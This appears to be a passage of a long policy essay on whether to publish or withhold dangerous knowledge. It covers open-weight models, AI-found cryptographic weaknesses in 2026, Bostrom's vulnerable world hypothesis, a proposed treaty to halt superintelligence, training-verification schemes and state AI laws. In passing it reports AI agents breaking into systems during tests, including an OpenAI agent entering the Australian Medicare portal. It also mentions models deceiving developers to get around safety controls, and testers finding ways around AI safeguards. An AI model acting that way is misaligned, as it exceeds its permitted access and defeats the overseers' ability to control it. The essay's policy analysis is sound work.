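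Publishing the warning about mirror-image cells was a gamble that it would help defenders more than attackers. It gave any future attacker a goal, but reaching that goal would take years of difficult research, whereas a funding body could change its policy soon after reading the report. A secret ban would have been useless, because laboratories can't avoid a goal they don't know about. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop, since mirror-image molecules may make good medicines and some of the tools for making them would also help to build a whole cell.

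Neither agreement restricted what people could say, so Berg's opponents and the mirror biologists' critics could publish their objections. Both sets of proposals also allowed new evidence to change their conclusions. Unlike Weizenbaum, who had wanted scientists to renounce some work without explaining why, these biologists wrote down their reasons for giving up work.

### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, is an unusual kind of publication because it gives people a working system as well as information. Anyone can run or alter an open-weight model.

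Liberals have good reasons to favour publishing a model's weights. Outsiders can examine the model without asking permission, small firms can compete with large ones, and no company or government has sole use of it. Safety research benefits too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen, an open-weight model, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained to write insecure code. Within months other researchers had found a pattern inside small open models that produced much of this behaviour, and could suppress it, work that required the models' weights.

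*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) draws on computer security, where experts came to agree, against intuition, that openness often protects a system better than hiding how it works. The analogy is imperfect because a lockmaker can publish a design and still keep the key secret, while a developer who releases a model's weights has no equivalent secret left. The public, rather than the model, may also be what needs protecting.

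Once developers publish a model's weights, they also can't recall them, fix downloaded copies, or see how people use them. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts and warned the targets. Closed models can be misused too, but the developer of an open model could not have cut off the group's access.

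Developers can estimate the danger before releasing a model. In August 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was weaker than o3, a closed model the company was already selling, and only slightly ahead of other open models in biology, so OpenAI released the ordinary gpt-oss. This test is sensible for a single release, but it can mislead when applied to many in a row. If ten releases each add 5% to what an attacker can do, the increases compound to 63%.

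A more hopeful approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Also in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this with texts about biological threats. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, and its other abilities hardly suffered. It could still use such material if someone supplied it in a question. The method is also much harder to apply to hacking, because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as breaking it.

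Companies can take a middle course by releasing a system in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published larger and larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 over nine months while it looked for misuse. It found little, and two graduate students had built a similar model before the largest version was out. The abilities at stake are now much greater. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to search for flaws together with selected partners, later about 200 organisations. Within weeks the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

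The head start that staged release gives defenders lasts only until somebody else offers the same abilities. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap is similar for hacking, a hospital that needs a year to repair its old systems would be exposed for nine months. With this problem in mind, more than 100 companies wrote in an open letter in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

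### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. Cryptographers trust a method after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. People have recently begun using AI models to try to break these methods too.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. ITWeb reports that the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it from an official competition the next day. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so publication did almost no harm and spared people a bad standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could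 check such an attack by running the code. Anthropic's other result, on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, took expert judgement to check.

The company's next finding was harder to handle. It concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie some of the "post-quantum" methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. According to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026), Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November. It published on 30 November, along with an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which included some of those cryptographers. The attack was harmless in practice because, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), it would need a quantum computer with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the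 observable universe.

Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* describes how two weeks of silence about a paper led to a panic. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly holding back discoveries about encryption. By the weekend people were saying that AI had broken RSA, a method that protects banks and websites. An entrepreneur who had been told about the paper posted a scrambled fingerprint of its title, and somebody worked out the title by the next morning. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that the review group's new website, which promised calm advice, added to the speculation. When the paper turned out to be harmless, some people blamed Anthropic for keeping it secret and concluded that there had been nothing to worry about.

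That conclusion was wrong, because there was a different secret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They said they had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

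Most other details come from unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies, including to a lesser extent Google, had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, two people told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise the standard form of RSA. Faisal also cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, before the rumours began, to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had reportedly told his staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on such problems, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

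VandeHei could not determine whether all the companies paused. Their joint statement does not mention a pause, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interpreted the statement as a sign that testing continued.

### Withholding a result and stopping the research

The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before, welcomed cooperation with security agencies and accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous results carefully. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing discovery. Cryptography is strong because people have attacked it openly for decades, and she thought nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a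 few laboratories.

The events support her on one important point. The NSA could warn everyone on 2 December only because somebody had looked for the weaknesses. If the laboratories had stopped looking in the summer, a hostile government might have found the weaknesses first, and nobody else would have known that the problem was urgent.

The strongest objection is that a discovery can be stolen as soon as it exists. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared China might steal such discoveries. If American companies are a year ahead, theft would give an attacker the result a year early, and the summer's agent incidents gave little reason to trust the companies' security. Goldwasser's argument also depends on defenders being able to act on the news, so it would be much weaker for a more contagious bird flu. *Fortune* disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption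 products, which gives her an interest in the subject, and the AI companies that quoted her have an interest in continuing their research.

Weak encryption is harder to repair than a software flaw but easier to counter than a germ. Post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, can replace it, but installing them everywhere takes years. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, while American and British authorities had been aiming for 2031. Governments can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, as the NSA says adversaries already do. A message sent in 2026 with a weak method stays exposed even if its sender changes methods in 2027, so upgrading late is an unrecoverable error for secrets that have to last.

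Defenders have an unusual advantage here because they can escape a weakness without understanding it, by moving to the new standards. The government could therefore tell everyone to switch while revealing very little about how to attack. No such warning is possible for most germs, because people need a specific vaccine.

Attackers can still learn something by watching the defenders. Zvi notes that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic-curve method. The announcement resembles the gap that Flyorov noticed in the physics journals, though it doesn't prove that the weakness exists, since quantum computers threaten P-256 anyway.

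### Who decides, for how long, and who may check

Wiener made his own decision not to share his paper in 1947, and he gave his reasons. In 2026 two companies and an intelligence agency decided together, and outsiders cannot judge their reasons without seeing the findings. The companies chose restraint this time, but both hoped to go public soon and could have had commercial reasons for choosing what to reveal.

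The NSA knows more about codes than any other American agency, and it also benefits when foreigners use weak ones. The agency had found the Windows flaw that shut down British hospitals in 2017, and had reportedly used it for spying for over five years. It told Microsoft only after learning that its tools had been stolen. According to Signal's *ndss keynote*, the American government once claimed an effective monopoly on encryption, and people spent much of the 1990s fighting over who could develop strong encryption and whether the state should be able to bypass it.

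An older, better-kept secret shows both the benefits and the harms of withholding knowledge. In the 1970s, IBM engineers designing a US encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. For about fifteen years, users of the standard were protected without knowing it, while designers elsewhere had no warning of the attack. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it.

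Officials can also withhold findings for reasons other than danger. In October 2024 about 40 researchers tested AI systems for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. According to sources cited in The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the agency never published the report because it feared a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. People who know only that a report is secret can't tell whether it was withheld for political reasons or because it was dangerous.

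VandeHei thinks the NSA's handling of the encryption findings was smart and proactive. He also reports that the agency examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He says "it's like a secret regulatory regime." Companies and citizens might accept or approve of such rules, but they can't publicly challenge rules they can't see.

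The lattice paper suggests a better arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that the review group had 21 cryptographers. They did not work for Anthropic, their names were public, and within about two weeks everyone else could check their verdict against the papers. No comparable group is known to have examined the weaknesses in the joint statement. The review group has also asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. A failed attack is of little use to attackers and shows defenders what they can still trust, so companies have much less excuse for keeping it secret.

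Eurasia Review proposes that review groups issue short, dated statements of what they know, what must stay confidential and what people should do. Its example is an asteroid discovered in 2024. The European Space Agency put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 at 2.8% on 18 February 2025 and 0.001% a week later, and people could follow the change. Cryptographers can't publish their data as freely as astronomers can, but they can say when they last reviewed the evidence and whether their judgement has changed.

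Secrecy about the weaknesses also needs a review date, like those set for software flaws, but neither company has named one so far. Their reason for silence should weaken as people move to the new standards. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but other organisations will take longer, and messages recorded earlier will stay vulnerable even after everyone has moved. If the companies wait until publication can harm nobody, they may wait for decades. Someone will have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and that decision would be easier to trust if the people who kept the secret did not make it alone.

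## Whether preventing catastrophe requires an illiberal state

Secrecy protects people only until somebody else makes the same discovery. If a discovery would let one laboratory or one person do irreversible damage, a government would have to find out what people were doing before the damage happened. Punishment would come too late, and no penalty deters a fanatic who expects to die. The government would have to watch everybody, and since a laboratory abroad could do the same damage, other governments would have to watch everybody too. The tension Pinker describes would then be real even if the fears were justified, because people would have to give up the open society to survive.

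### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck.

Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world in which atomic bombs are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that when Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he had realised that a bomb needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed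 the physics departments, but some of the dismissed students would have worked out the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, the police would have confiscated window panes and raided homes.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present condition, in which police can't reliably stop every serious crime, states can't reliably cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

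The remedy depends on who would do the damage, and Bostrom distinguishes four cases:

| Type | Who does the damage | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any individual or small group | Easy nuclear weapons | Policing that stops people before they act |
| 2a | A few powerful actors with strong reasons to act | Arsenals that reward whoever strikes first | Agreements that somebody can enforce |
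| 2b | Very many people, each doing a little harm | Much worse global warming | Rules for everyone, which states can enforce after the fact |
| 0 | Well-meaning people with bad luck | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution beforehand |

Mass surveillance mainly guards against weapons that anyone can make. It does little about rivalry between great powers, and may make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as this kind of rivalry, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. Applied to AI as it is now, his vulnerable world hypothesis therefore implies a need for agreement between a few governments and companies. It would imply a need for mass surveillance only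 if almost anyone could build a catastrophic AI.

### The freedom tag

To show what watching everyone would involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around their neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. If they find some, a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the footage and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people oversee the officers. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

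He thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to destroy a city whatever the penalty, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose devastating civilisation would take between ten and a million such people, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. Halving their number would then lower the chance of devastation by only about six percentage points, because the range spans five powers of ten and halving covers just 0.3 of one.

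The tag would also raise false alarms, as software that looks for dissidents does. If there were 8,000 plotters worldwide and the tag wrongly accused only one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after bombs had ruined several great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

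Readers often mistake the "freedom tag", the wearable surveillance device described in Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", for a proposal. Bostrom says his paper gives no overall verdict on surveillance or global government, and that he passes quickly over the dangers because people already know them. The dangers he mentions include that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His practical suggestions are much milder, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and a few closely monitored firms that make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. But he does hold that the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen both surveillance and global government, and that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the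 reason.

A state can't build reliable surveillance in the few days after a blogger explains how to kill millions, so Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might still be safer than one built hastily in a crisis. That is possible, but the system would exist even if no catastrophic technology ever appeared, and any later government would inherit it.

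Bostrom's definitions also bias the comparison between catastrophe and tyranny. He measures devastation by deaths and lost output, so a permanent tyranny that kept its subjects alive and productive would not count. But he counts institutional designs as inventions, so a system that could stop any act of resistance might itself be a black ball.

### Jonas on tyranny and caution

Forty years earlier Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis, asked whether democracies could be cautious enough to survive their own power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence, and that when forecasts conflict, people should give priority to the gloomy one. He called this a "heuristics of fear" because he thought people find out what they value by imagining its loss.

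Jonas was thinking mainly of slow ecological ruin, which voters could prevent only by giving up comforts for people not yet born. He doubted that they would. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) recounts his view that a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might become necessary, and that its leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good. His formula for the necessary restraint was "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". But he also hoped that the grim truth might inspire "not just the few but eventually the many".

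Critics have called Jonas an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen replies that Jonas's talk of tyranny is meant to frighten people into acting while they can still choose. This reading makes Jonas more liberal, but the warning works only if readers believe he might mean it.

Jonas was right that voters are slow to make sacrifices for a distant future, as the history of climate policy shows. But in 2020 voters in many democracies accepted severe limits on daily life within weeks, because Covid was killing people they knew. Jonas's tyrant has a worse problem. Nothing guarantees that he will have the right insights, and frightened subjects don't correct a ruler who lacks them. Nor can a government that lies to its people, even for good reasons, expect them to tell it the truth. Soviet engineers learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power. Nobody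 properly warned the operators, and in 1986 they pressed the emergency button that inserted the rods, and the reactor exploded.

### Thiel's world tyrant

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has the opposite fear to Jonas. In 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes his prediction that this figure will gain power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and promising "peace and safety". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who he says want a world government to stop science. According to Fortune (2026), he expects a choice between such a state and the collapse that would follow if it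 failed.

Without the theology, Thiel's claim is about institutions, and Bostrom had already made much of the same argument when he warned that a world government could be permanently captured. Thiel is unfair to Bostrom, who thinks that stopping technology altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Thiel developed the idea in a second essay, written with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine *First Things*. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) explains that in this account safety researchers are naive rather than wicked, and help to build the treaties and AI moratoriums that a later tyrant would need. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. The resemblance is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that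 if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is good. McCarthy made the same complaint about Weizenbaum's "obscene" hypotheses.

Thiel's suspicion of emergencies is also inconsistent. Reason reports that he praised the CIA's conduct in the Cold War, when "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse." A future tyrant could use the dangers of AI to excuse abuses in the same way.

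Pinker distrusts alarm about technology as much as Thiel does, but he finds Thiel's politics alarming. UnHerd reports that in a lecture for the Orwell Foundation in London in late 2025, he condemned the "utter lunacy" of reactionary movements in Silicon Valley and named Thiel as an example. He accused these movements of favouring monarchy and theocracy, and cited the Thirty Years' War as evidence that religion does not unify a country. The charge fits Thiel's own lectures less well than it fits the blogger Curtis Yarvin, whom Pinker also named and who wants to replace American democracy with something like a monarchy. In those lectures, Thiel called himself a classical liberal and worried about any fusion of church and empire.

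Pinker and Thiel disagree more deeply about what alarm over technology threatens. Pinker thinks such alarm is usually misplaced because free institutions can cope with new technology, so he can call for independent oversight of AI companies. Thiel sees global oversight as the danger.

### What a frightened government does

The bulk collection of American phone records, which Pinker blames on panic about terrorism, was as ineffectual as he says. The programme began after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2014 an official oversight board could not identify a single threat to the United States where it had made a concrete difference to an investigation. But by then it had run for over twelve years, and for most of that time citizens could not challenge it because the government would not admit that it existed. It ended after Edward Snowden exposed it, a court ruled against it, and the approaching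 expiry of the law forced Congress to vote in 2015.

An AI emergency might be harder to end than a terrorist one, because a terrorist threat can fade, but no event would prove that nobody was going to build a dangerous machine. New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that fear of superintelligence could push democracies into emergency powers. It proposes that legislators debate any new law in public, leave it open to challenge, limit its scope and make it reversible.

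### Two proposals to halt superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed. The public would have a say in when the ban ended, but the statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or how the ban would be enforced in the meantime.

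The following month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, offered one answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, which would control four things:

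- **Training.** The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations. Above that, developers would have to give their code and data to a new international body, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, apart from special exceptions such as medical systems.
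- **Chips.** Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings.
- **Factories.** Inspectors would watch the plants that make AI chips and track every sale.
- **Research.** Governments would restrict or forbid work on more efficient training, faster AI chips, and training spread over many places.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The rules would not cover most home computers, but a well-funded university laboratory would be close to the limit.

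Researchers would lose the most. MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them have the relevant skills. A scientist who found a cheaper way to train a model could not share it. MIRI compares this rule to the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Officials would interview researchers and protect informers. MIRI's precedent for finding researchers other work is a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful projects.

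The Asilomar rules and the proposal on mirror bacteria limited experiments but left people free to publish and argue, whereas MIRI's draft limits what people may tell one another. The draft would also be hard to apply, because methods that make a model follow instructions better often make it more capable. And a researcher who thought the danger had passed might have to ask the body whose powers depended on that danger for permission to gather the evidence.

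A council of two governments would run the system by unanimous agreement. It could impose sanctions, and as a last resort signatories could attack a facility with missiles or computer viruses, provided that they gave their reasons publicly and limited the harm. The two superpowers would keep each other from cheating, but neither would have much reason to protect a Kenyan programmer from decisions they made together, and the draft does not mention a court where she could complain. The treaty does better on reversibility. It would be reviewed every three years, and a country could leave after twelve months' notice, though it would first have to lose the means to build superintelligence.

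Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty opens "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judge the risk smaller than on the present course. This judgement depends on their view that building superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably prefer a milder treaty.

### Two measures under the proportionality test

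Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide how far a government may limit a freedom. A measure must have a legitimate aim, help achieve it, be the mildest measure that would, and do enough good to justify the limit on freedom. To help prevent an AI catastrophe, a government could require developers to report any training run above 10²⁵ operations, a size that about 30 models had passed by 2025. That would be much easier to justify under this test than putting government software on every private computer and phone to check what it was running.

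Both have the same legitimate aim. A court need not accept that the chance of extinction is high to recognize that aim, since the threat of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, which Pinker takes seriously, would be enough.

Requiring companies to report their training runs would help modestly, because officials would know which ones were training powerful systems and could send inspectors. A report would not make any system safe, though. Monitoring every device would do little more to prevent the largest dangers, because small computers would take too long to train powerful systems. An H100 chip running at half speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A home computer, with between a tenth and a third of an H100's power, would take between 100 and 300 years. Monitoring might catch someone using a downloaded model to plan an attack,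 but a careful criminal would use a machine without the monitoring software.

The two measures differ in whether a milder alternative would work as well. Voluntary reports would be milder than compulsory ones, but OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, which suggests that voluntary reports would be less effective. Monitoring every device fails this test because governments can instead look for large training runs in a small number of buildings. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments can follow the chips from there without entering anybody's home.

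The main drawback of monitoring is the risk of tyranny, since its financial cost is small next to the value of preventing extinction. At the $10 million that American agencies put on a life, everyone alive is worth $80,000 trillion. Monitoring that cost as much as Bostrom's tag, about $1.1 trillion a year, would pay for itself by cutting the yearly risk of extinction by one in 70,000. But suppose it also added one percentage point a year to the chance of a tyranny that nobody could remove, and that such a tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. To offset that harm, monitoring would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by half a percentage point, about 350 times as much.

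Universal monitoring would also give attackers a way into every device. In 2024, American newspapers reported that Chinese hackers had got into the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. With reporting, officials ask a few rich companies for facts about their own products. Monitoring every device fails the test, but reporting passes as long as officials ask only for what they need and keep trade secrets safe.

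### If training becomes cheap

This result depends on the price of training. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by roughly two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would become much easier to build, even on today's chips:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
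|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 years |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 days |

After eight years, a small firm could train the model in two weeks while staying well below the reporting threshold. If the model were dangerous enough, officials could no longer rely on tracking chips as a less intrusive way to find it, and the case for inspecting private computers would become much stronger. The risk of an AI catastrophe would then look less like Bostrom's rivalry between great powers and more like his example of easy nuclear weapons, which small groups could build.

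MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, because its treaty can leave home computers alone only if it stops people from discovering how to do more with them. Bostrom similarly argues that scientists should avoid laser methods of enriching uranium, which would make bomb material easier to produce. Such restrictions would limit free inquiry much more in AI than in uranium enrichment, because efficient training is a central part of AI research.

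The table may exaggerate the problem. Nobody knows whether methods will keep improving at that rate, and each year's most powerful systems will probably still need the largest data centres. A dangerous ability would therefore appear first where inspectors could see it, some years before it became cheap to reproduce. Reporting large runs is more useful if people spend those years preparing. China's efforts to make its own AI chips could shorten this period, since governments would then have another supply chain to monitor.

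### Checking without spying

Inspectors need not see everything in order to catch a cheat. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that works roughly like this:

1. Each chip regularly records a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but any change to them would change it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training.
3. Inspectors choose a few stretches of that record at random and rerun them in a secure room, to see whether they produce the same codes.

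If a developer had falsified 5% of the record, 60 random checks would expose the fraud about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The inspectors would see a small part of the work and would not need to see ordinary users' conversations.

Bostrom suggests something similar, which he calls "structured transparency", for surveillance in general. Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could look at the data, and whoever looked would see only what they needed. This applies Popper's control of the controller to a computer system, but it works only while the bodies are independent.

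The technology for monitoring AI training through chips is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continual physical access to the chips, and a government with its own laboratory might tamper with the hardware. These checks also show only how much training a company did, not whether the resulting model is safe.

### Building defences

A society that can survive an attack has less need to find out who is planning one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, based a political programme on this idea in 2023. He called it "d/acc", with the d standing for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and argued that people should speed up the development of technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He thinks they also favour freedom, because people who can protect themselves depend less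 on a powerful protector.

Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If cleaner air halved that number and quick home tests cut it by another 35%, each patient would infect 3 × 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.98 others, and the outbreak would slowly die out without anyone having had to watch the person who released the germ. But if each patient would otherwise infect twelve people, as with measles, the same defences would only reduce that to about four, and the disease would still spread fast.

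Nielsen, who also wants defences to come first, doubts that people can always tell a defence from a weapon. He cites researchers who accidentally made mousepox far deadlier while trying to make mice infertile for pest control. He also thinks people worry too much about whether a machine will obey, since an obedient superintelligence would be just as dangerous in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to develop weapons of mass destruction. On that view, there is still reason to watch the people who use obedient machines.

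Defences are also weakest against a machine that can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. In January 2025, Buterin proposed a fallback in case making companies liable for harm proved too weak. Large AI data centres would contain chips that stopped working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's AI computing by 90% or more for a year or two. Like Bostrom's surveillance system, this system would have to exist before the emergency. But every machine would use the same permit, so a government that abused the system to shut down a rival would lose its own data centres too.

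## How the dispute shapes AI law and policy

Milder laws, which require a few rich companies to tell officials what they are building, already exist. When Coxon's resignation raised the alarm in September 2026, California had one in force and New York had passed another. Neither law stops anyone from building anything, but the federal government had been trying to override them since the previous winter.

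### What California and New York require

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

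According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the bill adds protection for employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Coxon worked on the early training of models, so he might not have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. It allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that clause away. The final act exempts research at accredited New York colleges (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced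 a unit to enforce the act.

Neither law limits private use or tells researchers what they may study, but both compel companies to publish statements, which American courts treat as a limit on speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and extremism. A court would probably be more willing to accept a requirement that companies describe their own safety procedures, because those descriptions are more factual.

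Both laws therefore easily pass most of the proportionality test, but they are weakest on whether they achieve their aim. Under both, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or hurt. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, so the company could probably have kept quiet about it for 84 days, or for good, without breaking either law. California's law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has increased. Most of the summer's break-ins happened during tests.

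The reports also go only to officials. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York's public records law does not apply to them, and California has the same exemption. The exemptions have a good reason, since a detailed report might show attackers a weakness that nobody has repaired. But voters can't judge whether officials responded well to a report they can't read. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymized yearly summary. Releasing each report once the fault is fixed, as software researchers do, would serve the public better and add little risk.

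### The European Union's duties

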